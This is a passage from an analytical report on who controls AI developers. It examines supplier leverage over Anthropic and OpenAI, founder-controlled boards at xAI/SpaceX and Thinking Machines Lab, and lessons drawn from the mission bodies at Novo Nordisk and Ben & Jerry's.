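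The findings on Anthropic are now weak evidence of its position. When the CMA closed those cases, Google had publicly committed less than $3 billion and Amazon $4 billion. Both companies have since promised far more money and signed computing contracts worth more than $100 billion each.

### What the FTC staff found

The FTC staff report describes forms of influence that outsiders could not have found in a charter. At least one partnership allowed a cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company the right to advance notice of important decisions. One cloud company saw weekly data on revenue trends. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other's teams.

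Advance notice is less useful to these investors than to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because they have no directors of their own on the developer's board to alert. They can only object or use whatever leverage their contracts provide.

At least one contract also effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so the developer could not launch a new model on its own service first. A cloud company could use such a term to influence where and when customers got a model. But it could not force a release, because the developer could comply by withholding the model everywhere.

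The staff were also concerned about developers' dependence on their investors. Developers had agreed to spend much of their investors' money on the investors' own cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". Moving to another cloud provider could be slow and expensive. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its published code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design chips that customers can use only through their clouds, so leaving could mean rewriting software.

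Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key resources. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also left out or disguised many details to protect confidential information, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right. The documents they reviewed dated from 2024 or earlier, before Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights.

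### Can a supplier have more power than a director?

A director has one vote and must use it in the interests of the company and its stockholders. A supplier can bargain for its own benefit, and losing its services could hurt an AI developer far more than losing one vote on the board. In November 2023, Microsoft's computing power and job offers helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, though Microsoft had no vote on it.

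Anthropic's bills show how this pressure could work even if no supplier made a threat. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost about $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the year from October 2026, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is about four times the earlier rate of spending. Before voting to halt the release of a major model, the Trust's directors would know that Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe its minimum payments.

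The bills should put less pressure on them in the near term. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale, enough to cover that first year's commitments without any revenue. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it will eventually need much higher revenue or more outside money.

OpenAI has similar obligations. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The count includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend, and the terms for cancelling most of the contracts are not public.

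The opposing argument is that none of these investors can dismiss a chief executive, choose a successor or order a release. They can make a decision harder, but the directors can still make it. Even in the 2023 crisis, Microsoft could not dictate who joined OpenAI's new board.

Cutting off a developer would also be a risky way to influence a single decision. Google would probably break its contract if it stopped supplying Anthropic over a safety decision it disliked. If Google did not then resume service, Anthropic could end the contract, and Google would lose a customer that had promised it at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic also buys from Amazon and Microsoft, although they might not have enough spare capacity to replace Google quickly.

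Suppliers depend on the developers too. OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes this concentration as an enormous risk for Microsoft. A supplier in that position would find it hard to carry out a threat to stop serving its customer. However, the FTC staff found one cloud company that expected to resell its partner's computing capacity or use it internally if the partner could not pay. That would be easier when chips are scarce than when several suppliers have spare capacity.

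Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Outsiders would find such pressure hard to see, since it could be a private conversation about the next contract. It would probably work best when a developer urgently needed more money or computing power and had few alternatives.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently had other sources of funding. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google's remaining $10 billion of conditional funding is less than a tenth of what Anthropic kept from its listing and private sale, so threatening to withhold it should give Google less influence than it did when Anthropic was private.

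## xAI inside SpaceX, and Thinking Machines Lab: boards controlled by founders

Founders control the boards of xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. No mission body elects directors at either company. Elon Musk controls xAI through its owner, SpaceX, where he has enough stockholder votes to choose and replace the directors. Murati reportedly has more votes on her company's board than all the other directors combined.

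### xAI's first board and its benefit status

Musk formed xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to the state's business registry, SilverFlume (2023). TechPowerUp, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that he appeared to be its only director. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, was the company's secretary, an officer who need not be a director. That November, *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) listed both men under the board heading, again with Birchall as secretary.

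These accounts predate most of xAI's fundraising, so they do not show whether later investors gained the right to elect a director, as preferred investors in start-ups often do. Any such right had ended by June 2026. SpaceX owned xAI by then, and it had no preferred stock left when it listed its shares that month.

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", The Decoder reported. Nevada law required an outsider to assess its progress every year and required xAI to publish a report. Delaware's reporting rules for PBCs are looser.

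xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarised a CNBC report based on state records. The press did not report the change until August 2025. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no nonprofit parent for a regulator to protect.

When xAI made the change, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its own move away from nonprofit status. He testified in April 2026, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. He also acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

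Dropping its benefit corporation status probably had little effect on who controlled xAI. Directors of benefit corporations have wide discretion, and Musk may still have been xAI's only director. The public lost more, because a yearly outside assessment would have shown it what xAI was doing.

### The mergers with X and SpaceX

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an early version of its prospectus, treats both mergers as deals between companies under common control. Musk had been a director and officer of both X and xAI. After they merged, he was the combined company's president, treasurer, chief executive and a director.

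The merger with X gave xAI a stream of data and access to users, and left Musk in control. Since the SpaceX merger, the charter that matters is SpaceX's. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so its board is governed by Texas law rather than Nevada's or Delaware's.

The second merger also gave Musk more votes. In November 2025 xAI had granted him a stock award that would pay out as the company's value rose. By March 2026 he had earned about 25 million SpaceX shares from it, each with one vote. SpaceX then cancelled the award and those shares, and gave him 302 million restricted shares with ten votes each. He can already vote the new shares, but he can keep them only if SpaceX meets targets that include building huge data centres in space. The swap increased his votes from the award from about 25 million to about 3 billion, nearly 5% of all votes at SpaceX.

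### Who elects SpaceX's directors

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX was considering shares with extra votes for insiders and was adding directors ahead of a listing. SpaceX listed in June with the share classes set out in *S-1/A#2*, a later version of its prospectus.

| Class | Votes per share | Main holders | Directors it elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | The public, earlier investors and Musk | The minority, voting together with Class B |
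| B | 10 | Musk, with 91.6% of the class | 51% of the seats, rounded up, voting alone; the rest with Class A |
| C | None | Nobody at the listing | None |

Musk has about 82% of the vote and about 46% of the shares. Both figures include 1.3 billion restricted shares that he has not yet earned, which carry a fifth of all the votes. He can keep a billion of those only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Without any restricted shares, he would still have about 78% of the vote.

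Rounding gives Class B slightly more than 51% of the seats. The board had eight members at the listing, and 51% of eight is 4.08, so Class B elected five:

- Musk
- Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president
- Antonio Gracias, who runs the investment firm Valor
- Donald Harrison, a Google executive
- Luke Nosek, a venture investor who sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it

All stockholders together elect the other directors, who at the listing were the venture investors Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Roelof Botha of Sequoia joined as an independent director days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Class B stockholders still elect five of the nine directors, and Musk's 82% of the vote also decides the other four seats, so he can choose every director.

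The separate Class B vote would matter if Musk sold most of his stock. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so his sales would shrink the class. Other holders have about 477 million Class B shares. As long as Musk kept more than that, he would have a majority of the class and could still fill most of the board, even with less than 4% of the company's shares.

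This right lasts as long as one Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association that includes pension funds, objected to this in a letter to SpaceX (CII (2026)). Each Class B share also keeps its ten votes if Musk passes it to family members or to certain trusts and nonprofits. His heirs could therefore control the board long after his death, whereas the Anthropic founders' Class F share ends once too few of them remain. A nonprofit that received enough Class B shares could become a mission body, but nothing obliges Musk to create one.

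### How far SpaceX's board can resist Musk

Musk has one vote on the board, like every other director. If five of the nine directors thought a new Grok model was too dangerous, they could vote to stop its release. But Musk can remove any of them without cause. He has enough stockholder votes to remove directors and fill their seats by written consent, with no meeting and no notice to other stockholders, so the board's decision might last only until he replaced them.

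The other directors cannot dismiss Musk either, because under SpaceX's charter only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Morningstar points out that Alphabet and Meta also have founders' shares with ten votes each, but the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that boards at founder-led companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. Such a board might expect the founder to replace it afterwards, but it could at least force a public confrontation, which SpaceX's board cannot do unless Musk agrees.

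SpaceX planned to list with two board committees, one for audits and one for pay and nominations. Neither deals with AI safety. The whole board oversees major risks, and managers handle them day to day. The board can create more committees, but one devoted to safety would still consist of directors whom Musk could remove.

Some directors also have business ties that could make them reluctant to slow xAI down. Valor, Gracias's firm, leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total, and received $1.9 billion of that in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX did not count Gracias as independent, but it expected to put him on the committee that nominates directors. Because SpaceX has a controlling stockholder, that committee does not have to be fully independent.

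Google has no seat on Anthropic's board, but one of its senior executives, Harrison, sits on the board of SpaceX, which owns xAI, another competitor. He joined in 2015, long before SpaceX had an AI business. He now needs Musk's votes to stay on the board, so the seat gives Google access to discussions but no secure power.

Outside stockholders have few ways to intervene at SpaceX. To sue on the company's behalf, they need 3% of its shares, or about 390 million. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, a stockholder must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds about 18% of the votes combined, so a critic would have to ask Musk for support.

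### Murati's weighted vote

In May 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was preparing to lead a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that the deal would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a charter to weight directors' votes this way.

On a five-member board, the other four members would have one vote each and Murati would have five of the nine votes, exactly the number needed to pass a motion. The table uses the Shapley–Shubik index to show how much voting power she would lose if she had one or two fewer votes.

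| Murati's votes | Total votes | Votes needed | Murati's index | What the other four can do together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.20 | Pass or block anything |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.60 | Pass or block anything |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0.80 | Block anything |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 1.00 | Nothing |

Murati's five votes, 56% of the total, let her win any majority vote alone. With four, she would still need one ally. Enlarging the board would not help the other directors, because her total would grow with it. On a board of seven, she would have seven of the 13 votes.

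If Thinking Machines follows Delaware's default rules, the other directors also could not stop Murati by staying away from a meeting. When directors have unequal votes, those rules count a quorum by votes rather than by people, so she could hold a valid meeting alone. The other directors could question her, put their objections on record or resign.

Murati can block her own dismissal even if the other four directors on the five-person board vote for it. When she was at OpenAI in 2023, four of six directors were enough to dismiss Sam Altman.

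Stockholders could still remove Murati as a director, and she would then lose her extra votes on the board. The founders' shares make that difficult for investors. According to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, each founding stockholder's share has 100 times the votes of an ordinary share, so the founders together need only about 1% of the shares to outvote everyone else. This protects Murati only while enough of the other founders support her or she holds enough of these shares herself.

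### The departures of January 2026

On January 14, 2026, Murati told staff at a meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, for poor performance and talking to competitors. *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, in The Decoder, relays this account from The Information. Two more researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting, which reportedly caught Murati off guard. OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring all three, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026). Another co-founder had left for Meta the previous autumn.

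These departures would not have weakened Murati's vote on the board, which depends only on the number of other directors, but they could have affected the stockholder vote. If the departing founders kept their shares and the extra votes, people who now worked for competitors would have a say in whether Murati stayed a director. If they lost the extra votes, Murati's own shares would count for more.

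Investors would most naturally demand a change during a new funding round. Thinking Machines was valued at $12 billion in January and had been planning a round at a $50 billion valuation, which The Decoder wrote that the departures could jeopardise. A Delaware company's board must propose any charter amendment, so Murati could block one that reduced her vote. But investors could refuse to invest unless she agreed, and that threat would be stronger after the loss of several senior researchers.

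### Arguments for founder control

A founder with secure control can accept losses that investors would not. Investors often take control of a start-up's board in later funding rounds, but Murati's weighted vote would prevent that however many seats they won. If she wanted to spend a year making a model safer, the investors could not order its release.

Musk has similar freedom, and Texas law adds some protection. To hold a director of a listed company like SpaceX liable, a stockholder must show that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A decision to delay a profitable model out of caution would rarely meet that test, and most decisions to release one too early would not meet it either.

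A founder who controls the board can still have reason to care about the share price. Musk's restricted shares depend partly on SpaceX's market value, with targets that rise to $7.5 trillion, so a costly delay could reduce his reward. xAI must also keep paying for its computing equipment, whoever controls the board.

Founder control may also help a company move faster. SpaceX says that xAI opened the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. It compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site. The comparison favours xAI because Colossus was built inside an existing factory, and it is hard to know how much of the speed came from Musk's control. A founder who needs nobody's approval can commit money faster than one who must persuade a board, but can also release a model before disagreements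 about its tests are resolved.

Founder control also makes it clear who is responsible. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, the directors, Altman, Murati and Microsoft could all blame one another, whereas nobody could reasonably blame SpaceX's outside directors for a decision that Musk insisted on. But knowing who is responsible is less useful if nobody can hold that person to account. In April 2026, Musk had to answer for xAI's safety record because he had sued OpenAI. He tried to keep the subject out of the trial and failed, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

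SpaceX itself makes a narrower case for its structure. It argues that its takeover defences encourage a bidder to negotiate with the board, which could get stockholders better terms. That is a reason to resist a hostile bid, but it does not explain why the other directors should be unable to dismiss the chief executive.

### Nobody inside can refuse

The main argument against founder control is that it offers no protection from the founder's mistakes. Murati can win any board vote, and Musk can replace directors who outvote him.

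| Decision | SpaceX | Thinking Machines, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a model's release | A board majority, until Musk replaces it | Murati |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Musk, through Class B | Murati, while she remains a director |
| Replacing the other directors | Musk | Stockholders, with extra votes for founders |

A founder who cares about safety today may give it less weight later. Musk founded xAI with a legal commitment to benefit society, for example, but the company dropped that commitment 14 months later, in May 2024. That decision concerned the company's legal form rather than a particular model. SpaceX still describes Grok's purpose as "truth-seeking", but no trust or foundation has the power to decide whether Grok lives up to that.

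Employees are best placed to resist a founder who controls the board, because they can leave. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced a board to reverse itself by threatening to quit. The Thinking Machines departures show that a founder who controls every board vote can still lose senior researchers in an afternoon. Those departures reportedly concerned performance and contacts with rivals, so they do not show how staff would react to an unsafe model. Resignation is also a poor substitute for a vote, because the people who object most strongly are the most likely to leave, and the founder then makes the next decision without them.

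## Novo Nordisk and Ben & Jerry's: what happened when mission bodies used their powers

At xAI and Thinking Machines, nobody on the board can overrule the founder. Anthropic and OpenAI have mission bodies that could overrule management, but neither has openly done so since OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. More evidence comes from two companies outside AI: Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker behind Ozempic and Wegovy, and Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker. Each had a mission body with lasting powers over a business that also had to earn money for investors, and each body ended up in open conflict.

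In autumn 2025, the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk replaced the company's chair and six other directors in 24 days. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's first sued the company's owner in 2022. They had lost their seats by early 2026 and were still in court that September.

### How a foundation with 28% of the shares controls Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital, through an investment firm called Novo Holdings, but has about 77% of the votes. This is because the company's A shares carry ten times as many votes as its B shares, and the Foundation owns all the A shares. They make up about 24% of the capital, and the Foundation's B shares make up another 4%.

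With that majority, it can fill every seat that shareholders elect. Danish law also lets employees of larger companies elect some directors. In October 2025, shareholders had elected eight of Novo Nordisk's directors and employees had elected four.

### Seven directors in 24 days

Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and it had already replaced its chief executive that year. The board and the Foundation agreed that the board needed new members, but the board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*.

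The board gave in before shareholders voted. On October 21, Novo Nordisk announced that chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting. The board's statement, quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), cited the Foundation's majority of the votes among its reasons for calling the meeting. The seven were a majority of the twelve directors, but the Foundation had enough votes to replace them.

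On the same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as the new chair of Novo Nordisk. Sørensen had been the company's chief executive for 16 years. Some investors objected to one person chairing both bodies, but outside investors had only about 23% of the votes, so they could not have stopped the change even if they had all opposed it. The Foundation and Novo Holdings had proposed every candidate, according to Novo Nordisk's (2025) notice to shareholders.

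On November 14 the shareholders elected Sørensen, a vice chair and two other directors, Novo Nordisk reported. Another candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had dropped out, and the Foundation did not replace him. That left a board of nine:

| | Elected by shareholders | Elected by employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| After the November 2025 meeting | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Planned for March 2026 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

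For a few months, shareholder-elected directors outnumbered the employees' directors by only one. The Foundation left the new board to find two of the three additional candidates for the annual meeting in March, according to Novo Nordisk.

Because the Foundation elected directors, it could replace all of them except the four employee directors, whom it had not elected. It did not have to persuade the old board or go to court. Nor did it have to win a contested vote, since everyone knew how the vote would end.

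The episode offers much less evidence about whether a foundation would put its mission ahead of profit. The disagreement was about how to revive a drug business, and the Foundation, which had shares worth tens of billions of dollars, wanted the company to recover for much the same reasons as other investors. A mission body that wanted to give up revenue for safety would have the same legal power but could expect far more resistance.

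### Do foundation-owned companies do well?

Foundations control several other large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

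Earlier research had found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as other companies. This surprised economists, because a foundation has no owners who would get richer if it pushed managers harder.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) examines more than a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and measures how separate each foundation's board was from its company's management. Companies tended to perform better financially when the separation was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that more distant foundation directors see the company much as an outside investor would, and judge its managers by their results.

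On that measure, Novo Nordisk moved in the wrong direction when the Foundation's chair also became the company's chair. The finding is also relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, because most of its directors sit on the company's board. However, Hansmann and Thomsen measured profitability rather than loyalty to a mission.

Selection effects make all these results hard to interpret. A founder is more likely to give a company to a foundation when it is already large and profitable enough to support one, and such a company might have done just as well under another owner. Foundations whose companies failed early may be missing from the data. Ownership is also stable partly because many founders wrote charters that prevent the foundation from selling control.

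Performance could also affect separation. A foundation may leave a successful company alone and put its own people in charge of a struggling one, as happened at Novo Nordisk. The research gives good reason to doubt that foundation control ruins companies, but only weak evidence that it improves them.

### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's had no foundation with votes of its own. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it for $326 million, a price Unilever (2000) announced that April, the company's protection was a contract. Law Insider's *Exhibit (2)(b)* reproduces this merger agreement, which set up a board of eleven:

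- seven independent directors, who would choose their own successors
- two directors chosen by Meadowbrook Lane, a socially minded investment group
- one director chosen by Unilever
- the chief executive

The independent directors could win any full-board vote if they agreed, but the agreement gave Unilever much of the authority a board normally has.

| Matter | Who had the final say | What the other side could do |
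|---|---|---|
| The social mission and the integrity of the brand | The board, which had "primary responsibility" | Unilever promised not to prevent the company from meeting its obligations |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive | The board could block anything it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
| The annual business plan | Unilever, if the parties could not agree | The board could negotiate |
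| Choosing, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever | A committee of the board could take part in discussions |
| Finance and operations | Unilever | Nothing specific |

The board could therefore veto the chief executive's decisions on the brand, but Unilever chose the chief executive and might dismiss one who sided with the board.

The independent directors' seats were also less secure than they looked, because they depended on Unilever voting as it had promised. Unilever had agreed to elect whomever the independent directors named, and to remove one of them only if a majority of them asked for it in writing. The articles of incorporation attached to the agreement provided for a single class of stock, and Unilever owned all of it. The independent directors therefore had no share like the one that lets Anthropic's Trust elect directors itself.

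Whether they could make Unilever do so depended on a clause that barred anyone except the parties (Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's companies) from enforcing most of the agreement, with a few exceptions. Individual directors could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. A later version of the agreement, attached to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), also let two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, enforce promises such as keeping the company's "liveable wage" policy, and required Unilever to pay their reasonable legal costs. Nobody received a similar personal right to enforce the board's authority over the social mission.

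At the time, the arrangement seemed durable. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes Ronald Soiefer, a lawyer for Unilever, as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The Foundation, the company's charity, filed the brief jointly with the independent directors.

### From the West Bank to Gaza

For two decades the two sides mostly worked together. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the independent board kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients.

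Unilever's relationship with Ben & Jerry's broke down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In 2022 Unilever sold its Israeli Ben & Jerry's business, which allowed sales in the settlements to continue. The independent directors said Unilever needed their consent for the sale and sued in July. The two sides settled in December. The sale stood, but Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority over the social mission and to make payments to human rights groups and a company that buys almonds from Palestinian farmers.

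Fortune (2025) reported that the directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of "inappropriate muzzling". They alleged that Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they went ahead. They later said that Unilever had stopped an Inauguration Day post in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

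The dispute then reached the chief executive, Dave Stever. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation alleges that in February 2024 a Unilever executive told him, "You need to fix your board," and threatened to dismiss either him or the directors. In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it planned to replace Stever and gave the directors four days to respond. Unilever says that he resigned voluntarily. No court has decided who is right, but the agreement clearly gave Unilever the final decision on replacing the chief executive, as long as it first consulted the directors in good faith.

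Unilever also had good commercial reasons to object to some of the statements. It sells many other products, and customers and investors could blame it for what Ben & Jerry's said. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who sat on Unilever's board, was among the critics. The independent directors bore little of that risk. Fried and Reiter refer to this problem as "Ben & Jerry's Risk" in the title of their article about AI companies.

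### How Magnum changed the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept just under 20% of it. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within about ten days of the spin-off, Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and a nine-year limit on directors' service, counting years already served.

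The rules disqualified three directors, including the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. By late January, six of the board's eight members were gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

Magnum changed the eligibility rules for independent directors without the written request that the merger agreement required for removing one. It argues that changing who can serve is different from removing anyone. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that Unilever likewise calls the changes a lawful application of governance rules. The directors reply that a rule that forces out a sitting director amounts to removal.

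The agreement partly supports each side. It required every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct, but it also set one-year terms that directors could renew any number of times. The promise not to remove directors gives them very little protection if an owner can write new eligibility rules that apply to those already in office.

In ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026), the ousted directors claim that Magnum also changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors. Under such a rule, the independent directors could not have stopped a meeting by staying away, even if they had kept their seats.

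A better argument for Magnum's intervention than the one about eligibility is that outsiders could do little if the independent directors protected a colleague who had behaved badly, because those directors chose their own successors and only they could request a member's removal. In counterclaims filed in September 2026, Magnum alleges that Mittal put friends on the board and channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal's lawyers call this intimidation and say that Unilever executives had earlier dismissed some of the same allegations as slander. She is suing both companies for defamation.

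Even if the accusations are true, they would not explain why a company worried about one director needed rules that removed nearly the whole board.

### What the directors could enforce

Magnum removed Mittal in mid-December, but the ousted directors did not request a temporary restraining order until April 10. Judge Kevin Castel refused the request because they had waited too long, according to benjerry1, a newsletter sympathetic to them.

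On August 21, 2026, Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, mainly because of the clause about who could sue. The directors had argued that they could sue in the name of Ben & Jerry's to protect its mission, because otherwise only Unilever, or a chief executive it had chosen, could enforce Unilever's promises to the company.

Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on the directors' power to sue. But he held that the agreement listed all the board's powers and that suing in the company's name was not one of them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The contract's exceptions make this reading plausible, since they show that the drafters knew how to grant a personal right to sue when they wanted to. The result is still odd, because the board had primary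 responsibility for a mission that it could not defend in court.

The surviving claims fit the same pattern, in which the directors lost the rights that belonged to the company and kept only their personal ones. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the directors may challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement. The merger agreement lets individual directors enforce the rules on removal, and the directors were themselves parties to the settlement.

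Five days after the ruling, and before the remaining claims were decided, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors: Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes their experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech, so they are not obviously hostile to the mission. They may act independently, though what happened to the directors they replaced could discourage them. Ben Cohen, one of the company's founders, told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that Magnum had added them improperly. The company says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

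At the same time, the company announced that it intended to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which depended on it for money. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the Foundation had warned in July that its operations were at risk because Magnum had cut off its funding, while Magnum said it remained committed to providing it. The merger agreement allowed the owner to stop the contributions after ten years if the Foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

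The directors could still win the dispute over the eligibility rules, and a court might then restore some of them to the board. Meanwhile, Magnum has run the company for months with directors it accepts. Having to leave first and sue afterwards makes a director's right to keep a seat much weaker.

The Ben & Jerry's case suggests that contracts can help a mission body. The first lawsuit produced a settlement within five months, and Unilever might have overruled the board much sooner if there had been no agreement. The case also shows that an owner's promise needs someone with a clear right to enforce it, and enough time to do so before the owner makes changes that are hard to undo.

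### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Ben & Jerry's had one owner with all the votes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have many stockholders and their mission bodies hold shares that let them elect directors. An Anthropic investor could not do what Magnum did just by buying the company's ordinary stock. The Ben & Jerry's case is more relevant to powers that rest on contracts, as some of the OpenAI safety committee's powers do.

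Novo Nordisk's legal structure is closer to an AI developer's, but its Foundation could replace the board without endangering the business, because the patents and factories would stay where they were. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff could have taken much of their work to Microsoft. A mission body at an AI developer may have all the votes it needs and still worry that the company's best researchers will leave immediately if it uses them.

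The Novo Nordisk Foundation also does not have to decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell, because regulators do that after years of trials and can order a company to withdraw a drug that proves harmful. AI developers make most decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release themselves, sometimes within weeks. A court can award Ben & Jerry's directors their seats or their money years late, but it could not recall an AI model once people had copied its weights.

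## A board majority compared with a reserved veto

A mission body at an AI developer can have a board majority, a reserved veto over listed decisions, or both. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace a board because it had the votes to elect directors. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a contract that let them block certain decisions, but they needed a court to enforce it.

### What each power can do

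A board majority lets a mission body initiate action through the directors it chooses. They can dismiss a chief executive, tighten a safety policy, hire outside testers or move staff from a new product to security. They can also deal with problems that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its charter. But the mission body depends on these directors to make the decisions, and they owe duties to all the stockholders and get most of their information from management.

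A veto holder does not have to persuade any director, but it can only block actions, and only those that are on the list of reserved matters and that it hears about in time. A veto is little help when the danger comes from something the company already does, such as keeping a model's weights on badly protected servers.

A veto holder may also be freer than a PBC's directors to put the mission first, because the directors must normally weigh stockholders' returns as well. However, Fried and Reiter point out that under Delaware law a controlling stockholder can owe duties to the company even when it only blocks a decision. They doubt that this would restrain the OpenAI Foundation much, since the company's charter puts the mission first on safety and PBC law leaves wide discretion on everything else.

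In practice the two powers can overlap. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's old 61% rule for certain board decisions could have left the Trust's four directors with little more than the power to block, depending on what the rule covered. A veto holder can bargain for things it has no right to order, for example by agreeing to a merger only if the company hires more safety staff.

If a veto holder does nothing, the result depends on how the veto is worded. The release is blocked if it needs the holder's approval, but can go ahead if the holder only has a right to object. The result of a tied vote on OpenAI's safety committee also depends on the wording.

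### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). The person with formal authority lacks real authority when someone else knows more.

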